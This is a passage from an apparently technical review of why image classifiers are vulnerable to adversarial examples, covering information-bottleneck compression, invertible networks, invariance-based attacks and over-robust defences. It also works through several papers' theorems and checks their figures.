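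In a larger network without noise, trained on MNIST, the hidden layers retained much more than the digit's identity even as the classes separated. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive, and this was enough to distinguish nearly all of the 10,000 validation pictures, in the hidden layers and throughout training. Identifying one picture among 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, about four times as many as identifying the digit. Yet in the third layer, most individual neurons became slightly less informative during training, and pictures of the same digit moved closer together relative to pictures of different digits.

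Noise of the size used in these experiments does not seem to change a network much. On MNIST, the version without noise made about 50 errors, and versions with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 0.1 made 50 and 51. With a standard deviation of 0.5, errors rose to about 2,200. Results for lightly noisy networks are thus a reasonable guide to ordinary ones, at least for small networks and simple pictures.

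### Estimating information from samples

Adding noise makes the mutual information finite, but it can still be very hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that their estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, but their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For the small tanh network, whose widest hidden layer had ten neurons, they would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the results.

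McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied lower bounds on mutual information that hold with high confidence whatever the distribution. They proved that, with N samples, no method can guarantee a bound greater than a constant multiple of ln N, plus a constant. The number of samples therefore has to grow exponentially with the amount of information we want to certify. If a layer contains thousands of bits about a photograph, any such method will certify far fewer, because no collection of photographs is large enough.

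This limit matters especially for the second premise, which requires evidence that information is absent. A low estimate might mean that the layer has lost information, or only that the method couldn't detect it. Researchers can avoid the problem by assuming something about the distribution, such as the shape of the noise, but the answer then depends on the assumption. They can also build a network whose design determines how much information it keeps.

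### Networks that discard nothing until the last step

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network. It belongs to a family of designs that divide the numbers in a layer into two halves, a and b. The next layer keeps a and replaces b with

b + F(a),

where F can be a complicated function with learned weights. Anyone who has the result can calculate F(a) from the first half and subtract it from the second to recover b. Every such layer is therefore invertible, even if F itself discards information.

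The i-RevNet is invertible up to its last convolutional layer, so that layer's output is enough to reconstruct the original picture exactly. By the data-processing inequality, applied in both directions, the output has exactly as much information about the label as the picture does. It also retains all the information about lighting, background and other nuisances. Only the final step, which turns the output into category scores, discards anything. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon trained the network successfully on ImageNet and described the result as the first empirical evidence that a network can learn such a large task without discarding information before the final step.

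The i-RevNet shows that a network can do well on new pictures without losing information in its hidden layers. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon suggest that it generalises because its layers gradually separate the classes and bring pictures of the same class together. This resembles the clustering in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments, but it requires no loss of information, because two pictures of lions can end up close together without becoming identical.

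The i-RevNet was designed to be invertible, so it doesn't show how much ordinary networks retain. But many of them have a feature that works in the same direction. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives z + F(z) and not just F(z). To erase something from z, F would have to cancel it precisely. *What do your logits know?* (2026) names these connections as one reason why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tend not to compress. It also cites evidence that even their late layers contain very rich information. (Jacobsen and other colleagues later used invertible networks to construct attacks, which a later section describes.)

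### Language models

Recent studies have looked for the two phases in language models, where the input is the preceding text and the next token, a word or part of a word, serves as the label the model learns to predict. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) followed three models through training. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about the output rose first, then information about the input fell and the models approached the bottleneck's theoretical optimum. The model with 1 billion parameters behaved markedly differently.

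This is the best evidence so far that compression can occur in large modern networks, and it counts against the view that the 2017 result was peculiar to tiny tanh networks. But the study calculates information only about single tokens and sequences of up to four tokens. A model could lose some of that information and still retain a great deal about a longer passage. The smallest model also differed from the other two, so it is risky to extend the result to networks of other sizes or to image classifiers.

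Other studies change the objective or the network to bring about compression. *FlowNIB* (2025) uses a training objective that gradually shifts from preserving the input to predicting the output. Since the layers have different dimensions, it divides its information estimates by the square of the effective dimension, so the results are no longer amounts of information in bits. *IBNorm* (2025) replaces a standard component of language models, the normalisation step, with one meant to compress. It reports that stronger compression can improve results on some difficult tests. These are reasons to think that compression may be useful, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it. (Using a bottleneck to defend against attacks belongs to a later section.)

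### Little information or few features

The second premise is false in general if it means that a trained network's layers contain little information about the input beyond the label. The i-RevNet keeps the whole picture until the last step, and the ordinary MNIST networks kept several times more information than they needed. Some networks compress at a given level of precision, depending on their activation function, their size and how they were trained. Anyone who relies on this version of the premise would have to show that it holds for the particular classifier under attack.

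The premise could instead mean that the decision uses few features, whatever else the layers contain. This version holds up, and part of it is true by construction. An ImageNet classifier returns one of 1,000 categories, so its answer contains at most 9.97 bits, and the last step must discard nearly everything else in the picture. The i-RevNet is an extreme case because one layer contains all of the picture's information and the answer contains almost none of it.

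But the argument about adversaries requires those few features to depend on few parts of the input, which none of the measurements of compression can establish. With three perfect sensors, the first sensor's reading and the majority vote of all three have the same bottleneck score for every β, although flipping a single reading can change only the former. Amjad and Geiger give similar examples of networks that agree on every input in the distribution but respond differently to small distortions, a difference that doesn't affect the bottleneck objective. To find out which parts of a picture a decision depends on, one has to change the picture and see whether the decision changes.

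The surviving version also limits what the data-processing inequality can contribute. If the hidden layers still contain the evidence that the last step ignores, a new last step could use it. Retraining only the end of the network, or adding a check that reads an earlier layer, could then correct some of the network's mistakes without more information from the picture.

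## Changes to the input that the classifier ignores

A classifier returns one of a limited number of categories, so many different inputs must lead to the same answer. An adversary can exploit the discarded information most directly by searching among those inputs for one whose true label is different.

### Pre-images

The pre-image of a feature value z is the set of all inputs with that value, {x : h(x) = z}. If a classifier uses only the first of three sensors, the pre-image of the reading 1 consists of the four inputs 100, 101, 110 and 111. Under the stricter definition, an invariance-based adversarial example is an input from the same pre-image as the original but with a different true label. If the true label is the majority reading, an adversary who changes 111 to 100 changes the true label without leaving the pre-image.

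In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues defined pre-images at three levels: inputs with the same output at a hidden layer, inputs with the same logits, and inputs with the same prediction. Each set lies inside the next, because the logits depend only on the hidden layer and the prediction depends only on the logits.

A good classifier should give the same answer for a lion in sunlight and the same lion in shade, so a large pre-image is not a fault in itself. It is a problem when one pre-image contains both lions and garbage trucks.

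### Swapping the ignored part of a picture

Finding a whole pre-image is very hard for most networks, so Jacobsen and colleagues used their fully invertible network, whose output divides into the logits Z and the ignored remainder R. It is an i-RevNet without the final calculation that mixes all the output numbers to produce the category scores. Its error rate on ImageNet is 29.5%, close to those of two widely used networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

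To attack it, they took Z from one picture and R from another and ran the network F backwards on the combination:

x′ = F⁻¹(Z₁, R₂).

The new picture has exactly the same logits as the first, so the network gives it the same probability for each of the 1,000 categories, but it looks like the second picture. In the paper's examples from MNIST and ImageNet, the ignored part determined almost everything a person would notice. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, which look fairly natural apart from occasional coloured artefacts. The paper includes no count of how people labelled them.

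A standard ResNet-152, which is not invertible, has the same weakness. Researchers started from various pictures and adjusted each one in 3,000 small steps until its logits nearly matched those of a chosen target image. The adjusted pictures still showed their original content. The attack did not limit the size of the change.

They also tested the invertible network on an artificial problem in which the true label is certain. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions, at a distance of either 1 or 10 from the origin, and the network has to tell which. It made no errors on 100,000 new points, but the swapping attack found directions in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained only on R, the part the network ignored, also made no errors and did not have this weakness in those directions, so R contained the evidence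 that the network had failed to use.

A simpler classifier shows how this can happen. It calculates the distance using only 99 of the 100 coordinates. For a random point, the last coordinate contributes very little to the distance, so the classifier can still be right every time. But an adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing that coordinate alone.

In its 2019 paper, the group used a similar classifier, which ignores 10 of 500 dimensions, to show that the same ignored dimensions can allow both kinds of attack. The spheres now have radii of 1 and 1.3. An adversary can increase the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it reaches the outer sphere, and the prediction stays "inner". For an outer point, the adversary can shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses until the prediction changes to "inner", and increase the ignored ones to keep the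 point on the outer sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that testing only one kind of attack would make one sphere appear safe.

### Why ordinary training allows it

As before, the chain rule divides the label information between the used and ignored parts:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;R|Z).

Cross-entropy rewards only the first term, so once the second is zero, the network gains nothing by using further evidence. Taking the two parts in the other order shows how much label information R may still hold:

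I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;Z|R).

With three perfect sensors and a classifier that uses only the first, I(Y;R|Z) is zero, but I(Y;R) is 1 bit.

Jacobsen and colleagues found the same redundancy in their MNIST network. The logits gave the wrong digit for 0.39% of test pictures, while a separate classifier trained on R, the remainder that the network ignored, was wrong for only 0.34%. The remainder was thus at least as good a guide to the digit as the logits, so an adversary can combine the logits of a 3 with the remainder of a 7.

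### A loss that penalises ignored evidence

Their remedy is to remove label information from R during training. They add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from R, and train the main network to make it fail. If q and r are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the correct label, the independence cross-entropy loss is

average of log₂(1/q(Y|Z)) − average of log₂(1/r(Y|R)).

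The main network minimises this difference and the second classifier maximises it. If both classifiers are ideal, the loss equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|R), or I(Y;R) − I(Y;Z). The network therefore lowers the loss by moving label information from R into Z. In practice, the loss also includes a term that encourages Z and R to be independent.

They then prove a theorem about what happens under attack. Let I denote information in the training distribution and I′ information in the attacked inputs. Suppose that training succeeds completely, so I(Y;R) = 0. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

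- I′(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;R), which means that the attack does not make the ignored part more informative about the label.
- I′(Y;Z|R) ≤ I′(Y;Z), which means that the used part is no more informative to somebody who knows the ignored part. This excludes synergy, where two parts together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

By the first assumption, I′(Y;R) is zero. The chain rule and the second assumption then give

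I′(Y;X) = I′(Y;R) + I′(Y;Z|R) ≤ I′(Y;Z).

By the data-processing inequality, I′(Y;Z) cannot exceed I′(Y;X), so the two are equal. The used part contains all the label information that remains after the attack.

The published theorem is the stronger claim that I′(Y;Z) equals I(Y;X), the information before the attack. The proof doesn't establish this equality, which is false in general. An adversary who replaces every picture with a blank one satisfies both assumptions but leaves no information about the label.

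The conclusion also depends on the assumption about synergy. Suppose the label is A ⊕ B, the exclusive-or of the two separately tossed coins from earlier, so it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. If Z = A and R = B, then I′(Y;Z) is 0 and I′(Y;Z|R) is 1 bit. The second assumption fails, and so does the conclusion, because the input carries 1 bit about the label and the used part carries none.

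The three perfect sensors can produce exactly this situation. An invertible network could output

Z = X₁ and R = (X₁ ⊕ X₂, X₁ ⊕ X₃).

In training the sensors always agree, so R is always (0, 0) and contains no label information. The independence loss is at its minimum, even though the classifier relies on a single sensor. If an adversary flips that sensor half the time, Z becomes random and unrelated to the label, and R records only whether the sensor was flipped. The exclusive-or of Z and either number in R still gives the original coin, but the classifier uses only Z.

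Another invertible network could output the majority vote as Z and keep the same R. It has the same training loss, and no single flip changes its answer. The independence loss can't distinguish between the two networks, and the term that encourages independence doesn't help, because a constant R is independent of everything. The networks differ in whether the assumption about synergy holds under attack, which we can't determine from the training data.

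### What the new loss achieved

On MNIST, the new loss left the accuracy of the logits almost unchanged, with a test error of 0.38%. The error of the classifier trained on R rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Swapping the ignored parts of two pictures now changed the style of each digit but not which digit it was.

However, guessing digits at random would give an error of about 90%. By Fano's inequality, an error of 27.7% means that R still carries at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, so the theorem's assumption that I(Y;R) = 0 was far from true. The training method cannot guarantee it either, because the second classifier gives only a lower bound on the label information in R. If that classifier is too weak, R can contain label information that the loss doesn't penalise.

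Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the loss on digits with an added cue. In one experiment, the position of a single extra pixel identified the digit in every training picture, and the test pictures had no extra pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture in training, and the test pictures had random textures.

| Cue | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
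|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, removed for the test | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Texture, randomised for the test | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The table gives error rates on the altered test pictures. The paper highlights a gain of up to 38 percentage points over the ResNet, but with the same network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. The classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy clearly discarded evidence, because removing one pixel made it wrong more often than right even though the digit was still in the picture.

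### Defences that enlarge the blind spot

Some defences work by making a classifier ignore more. In MNIST, most pixels have values close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a classifier that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 is hardly affected by ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.5. But an adversary can draw extra strokes of brightness 0.49, which is enough for a person to see a 4 instead of a 1. Rounding erases these strokes and makes the two pictures identical.

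Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why this problem extends to defences based on any of the usual norms. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the picture x a different true class. A defence that keeps the prediction constant for all changes up to a limit larger than ε*(x) must be wrong about the picture at ε*(x). If the limit is smaller, harmless changes just outside it may still change the prediction. A distance measure would avoid this dilemma if it placed every picture of the same class closer than every picture of a different class. But they prove that such a measure could be used to classify perfectly, so finding it is as hard as the original problem.

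Their attack on MNIST starts with a digit and finds the most similar training picture of a different digit, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For an ℓ₀ attack, an algorithm groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies only the clusters needed to change the digit. Successful attacks alter about 25 of the 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ attack instead changes every pixel's value towards its value in the other picture, up to the limit. The method does not use the classifier, so the same pictures can test any classifier.

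Forty people labelled the results. They saw a new digit in 55 of 100 pictures from the ℓ₀ attack, 21 of 100 from the ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.3, and 37 of 100 with a limit of 0.4. The 2019 paper reports 48 and 14 for the first two attacks under a stricter rule, which required at least 70% agreement on the new digit. The next table shows how often classifiers agreed with people on the pictures whose label had changed.

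| Classifier | ℓ₀ attack | ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | ℓ∞ limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, which reduces pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 gives 92% accuracy against perturbation-based attacks of that size, while the undefended network scores 0%. But the undefended network scores higher on pictures changed within the same limit so that people label them differently. The column for these changes covers only 21 pictures, so 33% is seven of them.

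The comparison also depends on which undefended classifier is used. The 2019 paper used the same defended classifiers but reported only 54% agreement for its undefended one on the ℓ₀ pictures, slightly below the 56% for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit. A second experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained versions of one network with progressively larger limits, is more convincing. Agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even limits below 0.1 made the network more vulnerable to these attacks than an undefended one.

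They also tested a defence whose designers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test pictures, no change within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 could change the prediction from the original label. On the 100 attacked pictures, the prediction matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then edited 50 pictures by hand within the same limit, and the match with people's labels fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the same prediction even when a change within the limit alters the true label.

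### Why excessive robustness can look accurate

A classifier that ignores the true class may still do well on ordinary pictures. Tramèr and colleagues use a small example to show why. The label is 1 or −1. One number, x₁, is half the label, and its sign alone determines the true class. A second number, x₂, equals the label in nearly every training example but is almost unrelated to it in the wider world.

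A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is nearly always right on the training distribution. Since x₂ is either 1 or −1, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99 alters its prediction. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true class, and the prediction stays the same because the classifier has discarded x₁, the feature that defines the label, in favour of one that is harder to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example from MNIST, where the number of bright pixels is a fairly good indicator of an 8 and remains so under changes of up to 0.4.

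One possible remedy is to add training examples that break the misleading link. Rotating and shifting the digits before each simulated attack made it harder to train a network to withstand very large changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

The evidence is weaker for photographs, because current defences withstand only much smaller changes. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, a tenth of the smaller MNIST limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures. They also cite defences designed to withstand changes of 32/255, a limit that may be too high.

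Adversarial training can also make the deeper layers of a network sensitive to more changes in the input. Engstrom and colleagues found it hard to give two pictures from different classes nearly the same logits in a robust network, although the 2018 attack did this easily in ordinary networks. That attack can change a picture by any amount but has to match all the logits, whereas the MNIST attacks make limited changes and have to preserve only the prediction. A defence can therefore make one kind of attack harder and the other easier.

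### A test with provable labels

All these results depend on people's judgement of ambiguous digits. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) avoids this by using a problem whose right answer an algorithm can compute. The input is a network of points joined by links, each with a weight, and the task is to identify the links in the tree that connects all the points with the smallest total weight. Attaching a second network through a single link never changes which of the original links belong to the tree, but attaching it through two links can, because it creates an alternative route between points in the original network.

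Dong and Qin trained a neural network to give the same answer when a second network is attached through one link. On small examples, this reduced the share of cases with wrongly changed predictions from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. Accuracy on the original problems barely changed. But the network also partly learned to ignore attachments altogether. In cases where an attachment through two links did change the right answer, its response rate fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

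This loss appeared in some tests but not in others. When Dong and Qin changed the answer by altering a cost inside the original network, the response rate stayed near 99.5%. The training had reduced sensitivity only to changes like those it taught the model to ignore.

They also avoided the trade-off by using an algorithm to divide the input into blocks that affect the answer independently, then running the conventionally trained network on each block separately. This removed every observed error of the first kind and preserved the network's response to both kinds of real change. The method depends on knowing exactly which parts of the input are irrelevant, and nobody knows that for photographs.

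### How much of the input space a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 90%. This set is part of the prediction's pre-image. To sample from it, they started with a picture of random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of, say, "cat", stopping as soon as it passed 90%.

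They measure how many directions the samples vary in with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their principal directions. If all the variance lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is equal in all D directions, the ratio is D. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs of a class, it is about 10. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 has a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

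The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so they conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more pictures to a class than people do. They propose that this also causes perturbation-based adversarial examples, since a set that fills nearly all of the input space will lie close to any picture.

The measurement depends heavily on the starting point. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, by the approximation D/(1 + D/N) for N samples in D dimensions. A tiny change to a noise picture is enough to make an undefended network classify it as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise and their ratio is almost the same. The result shows that pictures the network confidently classifies as cats exist close to nearly any noise picture, but it doesn't establish the shape or volume of the rest of the set. The comparison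 is also uneven, because the photographs come from a dataset, while the network's samples come from a search that begins with noise.

The same experiment with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, gave ratios above 135,000. A caption of random letters produced about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". This fits the explanation that most of the measured variation comes from the starting noise.

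A person would not assign noise to any class, so these samples do not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of invariance-based adversarial examples, which requires a new true label. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) provides more direct evidence. Its algorithm moves one picture towards another of a different class, but only in directions that leave the network's confidence unchanged. On common image classifiers, it produced pictures that looked like the second class but that the network still confidently assigned to the first. Confidence in the first class also stayed high along the whole straight line between the original and final pictures.

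Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher accuracy under attack had lower participation ratios. The method itself produces part of this link, since a robust network requires larger changes to the noise, and those changes make the samples more alike. The most robust networks still had ratios of around 250. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, however, some samples for the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, although the search started from noise.

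## Why reliance on few features can make small changes decisive

Unlike the attacks in the previous section, which change what a classifier ignores, a perturbation-based attack has to change what the classifier uses while changing the input only slightly. Xie, Yi and colleagues at the University of Iowa argue that compression makes this possible, because an adversary can concentrate the whole change on the few features that the decision depends on. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), they call fragility "an unavoidable consequence" of such compression. Yi and colleagues give the full proofs in a longer paper from the same year.

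### The codeword model

Both papers compare a classifier to a radio receiver. A transmitter sends a message as one of several agreed signals, called codewords, and the receiver must use a noisy recording to work out which one was sent. For a classifier, the label corresponds to the message, but the signal also depends on nuisances, such as the pitch, accent and mood of a person speaking a sentence. Each label therefore has a large set of codewords, one for every combination of nuisances.

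The model assumes that codewords with different labels are at least a certain ℓ₂ distance apart, so an ideal classifier that uses the full input can label every codeword correctly. The actual classifier uses only M features computed from the N numbers in the input, with M much smaller than N. The model also assumes that any two codewords with different labels differ in at least one feature.

Under this disjointness assumption, the features determine the label of every codeword. In the notation of the data-processing inequality, I(Y;X|Z) = 0 for inputs without noise, so compressing these inputs loses no information about their labels. Fragility in the theorems therefore results from distances rather than from lost label information.

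### Random and worst-case changes

Yi and colleagues prove one theorem for any smooth function h. Consider all the tiny changes of a given length that an adversary could make to an input. The change that moves the features farthest moves them at least

√(N/M)

times as far as a random change of the same length does on average. For a network that turns 784 MNIST pixels into 10 outputs, this factor is 8.9. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values and 1,000 logits, it is 12.3.

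The proof treats h as a matrix with M rows and N columns, which is accurate for tiny changes. The matrix stretches or shrinks changes along at most M perpendicular input directions, by factors called singular values. Changes in all other directions leave the features unchanged. The most damaging change lies along the direction with the largest singular value, σ₁. For a random change of length 1, on average only M/N of the squared length lies in these M directions, and the matrix stretches that part by a factor of at most σ₁. The average effect of a random change is therefore at most σ₁√(M/N).

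The theorem compares how attacks and random noise affect the same classifier. The ratio could be large because the classifier is fragile under attack or because it is unusually steady under random noise, and the theorem does not distinguish the two cases. It also gives how far the features move, which may not be far enough to change the prediction.

The group's other theorem does include a decision. The features are now Ax, where A is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers. Suppose that the input is a codeword and that the nearest codeword with a different label is at a distance D. The classifier gives that other label whenever the features match those of some point within a radius r of the other codeword. For large M, and leaving out correction factors close to 1, the theorem states:

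- An attack of length √(M/N) D − r is enough to produce the wrong label.
- Random noise shorter than D − r√(N/M) does not produce it.
- Comparing the full input with the codewords for the wrong label exposes any successful attack shorter than D − r.

With 784 pixels, 10 features and a radius of 1, the formulas give these lengths:

| Distance D | Attack that is enough | Random noise tolerated | Attacks that the full input exposes |
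|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.15 | up to 9 |
| 20 | 1.26 | 11.1 | up to 19 |

The attack can be so short because the projection shrinks the distance between codewords but not the radius of the ball around each one. Most of the difference between two codewords lies in directions that a random projection drops, so a distance of 10 becomes about 1.13. The radius stays at 1 because the ball extends in every direction, including those the projection keeps. This leaves a gap of about 0.13 between the codeword's features and the wrong region. The figures for random noise are conservative because they allow for noise that moves the features straight towards the wrong label.

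The formulas hold for large M, so the example with 10 features is only an illustration. With so few features, the projected distance typically varies by about 23% from one random matrix to another, so the length an attack needs might be 0 or 0.39 instead of 0.13. The first row of the table is also flawed because two balls of radius 1 overlap when their centres are 1.13 apart, and the rule gives two labels to any input whose features lie in the overlap. At a distance of 20, the balls no longer overlap.

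### What the proofs use

Both proofs rely on the lengths of projections. The linear theorem also relies on concentration of measure, which here means that almost all random directions in a high-dimensional space have nearly the same share of their length in any given M dimensions. Neither proof uses the data-processing inequality, which cannot replace these steps because it concerns mutual information, and mutual information does not depend on distances.

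The linear theorem also depends on drawing the matrix at random, independently of the codewords. Networks learn their features from examples, so they could learn ones that preserve the distances between classes. A case with only two codewords shows how much the choice of matrix matters.

### Two codewords in noise

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input x is the corresponding codeword, c₀ or c₁, plus independent normal noise with the same variance on each of its N numbers. This is Turgeman and Tirer's model with the codewords as class centres, so the weighted sum (c₁ − c₀)·x is a minimal sufficient statistic for any N. Up to scale, this sum is the projection of x onto c₁ − c₀.

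The ideal classifier picks the nearer codeword, which depends only on this projection. A classifier that receives only the projection can therefore make the same decision for every input, attacked or not. If the codewords are 10 apart, an adversary who starts at one of them has to move the input by 5 to reach the decision boundary of either classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the lowest possible error under ℓ₂ attacks for this model, and this rule achieves it, so using the remaining information could not reduce the error further.

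Now suppose that the classifier keeps a different single number, the projection on a direction at an angle θ to the difference. The codewords' projections are 10|cos θ| apart, and the adversary needs a change of only

5|cos θ|.

For a random direction in 784 dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/28, so a change of 0.18 is enough to change the decision. Both classifiers reduce 784 numbers to one and can distinguish the noise-free codewords. For both, the ratio in the theorem about smooth functions is at least √784 = 28. The aligned classifier's ratio is large because it resists random noise, and using the full input would not make it more robust to attack.

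Relying on few features does not have to make a classifier fragile, even when there are many codewords. For ten codewords, one per label, nine numbers are enough to preserve all the distances between them. If each label has a huge set of codewords, a small linear projection may not preserve all the distances, but ten nonlinear features are still enough for the ideal decision. The ideal classifier can compute the distance from the input to the nearest codeword of each label and pick the label with the smallest distance.

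The damage in the codeword model therefore comes from misaligned compression, which keeps directions in which the classes hardly differ. The best direction also depends on the kind of attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a classifier can do better by ignoring a number that would help it without an adversary, as in the earlier example with two unequal numbers.

### A gap that grows with dimension

The Iowa group's later explanation centres on direction. In *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that a gap between tolerance of random changes and tolerance of worst-case changes cannot explain why neural networks are fragile, since almost every classifier has one, including the optimal classifier. They instead compare a network's worst-case tolerance with that of an optimal classifier.

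The simplest construction has d training points, each consisting of d independent standard normal numbers and each with its own label. When d is large, the distance between any two points is close to √(2d), so a classifier that picks the nearest training point can tolerate any change of size up to about √(d/2). The network is linear, with one output per label, and gives exactly 1 for a point's own label and 0 for all the others. With high probability, an adversary can make the network prefer another label by using a change whose size does not grow with d.

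The proof uses the QR decomposition, which constructs perpendicular directions from the points. The first direction runs along the first point. The second runs along the part of the second point that is perpendicular to the first direction, and so on. The last direction, q_d, is perpendicular to every point except the last one, x_d. Since the output for label d has to be 0 at all the other points, it can depend only on the component of the input along q_d.

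The point x_d has a length of about √d, but its component along q_d is only as large as a single standard normal number. An adversary who removes this component reduces the output for label d to 0. Adjusting the component along the previous direction, q_(d−1), raises another output to 1. If R denotes the table of components that the decomposition produces, the whole change has the length

√( (R_(d−1,d−1) − R_(d−1,d))² + R_(d,d)² ).

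Its root-mean-square value is 2 for every d. With 784 dimensions, the nearest-point classifier would tolerate about 19.8.

This network turns d input numbers into d outputs from which the input can be recovered exactly, so no mutual information is lost at any stage. It is still fragile because each comparison between two outputs depends on a direction in which the corresponding points barely differ from the others.

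The requirement that the outputs be exactly 0 or 1 forces the network into those directions. The nearest-point classifier is also a linear network if we allow constants in the outputs:

f_i(x) = x_i·x − ½‖x_i‖².

The largest of these outputs belongs to the nearest point. This network has the same number of inputs and outputs as the fragile one and is correct on the same training points, yet it tolerates changes of up to about √(d/2). Gao and colleagues defend their condition by arguing that it simplifies the analysis and that its predictions match the networks they trained.

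Another construction has 2ᵈ points and two labels. Each point is Az, where A is a random matrix and z is a list of d plus and minus signs, the last of which is the label. The distance between the classes still grows in proportion to √d. A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 must ignore the first d−1 signs, so it can use only the direction perpendicular to the first d−1 columns of A. The last column is about √d long, but its component in that direction is again a single normally distributed number. Moving a point by twice the size of that component along this direction can turn +1 into −1 or −1 into +1. Gao and colleagues also extend the results to deeper linear networks.

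For a nonlinear network, let g be the difference between the outputs for two classes, and let θ be the angle between its gradient ∇g and the straight line from an input to the nearest point of the other class. Along that line, g changes at a rate of ‖∇g‖ cos θ. An adversary can instead follow the gradient, along which g changes at the full rate ‖∇g‖. If the gradient has a similar size everywhere and cos θ does not change sign, the length of the adversary's route is that of the straight line multiplied by the average of |cos θ|.

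In the 2019 papers, "feature compression" meant having far fewer features than inputs, but in this argument it means a small cosine. Gao and colleagues state that a network is not adversarially fragile if it uses the same direction as the optimal classifier, as the projection onto the difference between two codewords does.

### Tests on trained networks

To test the construction with 2ᵈ points, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 12 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons on all 4,096 points. Before training, they multiplied every column of A except the last by 5, which leaves the predicted attack size unchanged. They then compared the predicted fraction of the optimal tolerance with the fraction they calculated from the trained weights.

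Nine of the ten networks in the main table matched the prediction closely. For example, one had a predicted fraction of 0.148 and a measured fraction of 0.166. The exception had a predicted fraction of 0.074 and a measured fraction of 0.779. It classified all the training points correctly, but its weights were almost perpendicular to the direction the theorem requires, so perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network satisfies the theorem's condition. In a further set of 50 runs, 20 networks reached perfect accuracy, and 18 of these came close to the required direction. For those 18, the predicted fraction averaged 0.328 and the measured fraction averaged 0.365.

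The theory also fitted small networks with ReLUs. With 17 inputs, a gradient-based attack needed a perturbation about 15% as long as A's last column, and the cosine was also about 0.15. But these networks have too few inputs to show convincingly how the gap grows with dimension, and each additional input doubles the number of points.

In the MNIST test, Gao and colleagues took five pictures of a 7 and erased enough of the upper left stroke in each for the network to classify it as a 1. They took half the distance between the original and the edited picture as the smallest change that would make a person see a 1. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that distance, so at least some of the pictures were fairly robust by this standard. The cosine at the original picture ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 and was close to the attack fraction only for the first picture. A prediction that followed the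 gradient along the whole line matched four of the five pictures well, but it gave 35% for the one whose attack needed 82%.

Attacks on four ImageNet photographs of English springer spaniels made Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image classifier, label them as Afghan hounds. The attacks moved the photographs by 5.80 to 5.87, while the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds were 161 to 198 away.

| Photograph | Predicted share of half the distance | Share that the attack needed |
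|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 6.8% |

The right-hand column shows each reported attack size divided by half the reported distance. For the first two photographs, the paper gives slightly higher shares (7.2% and 8.3%), which do not follow from its own measurements.

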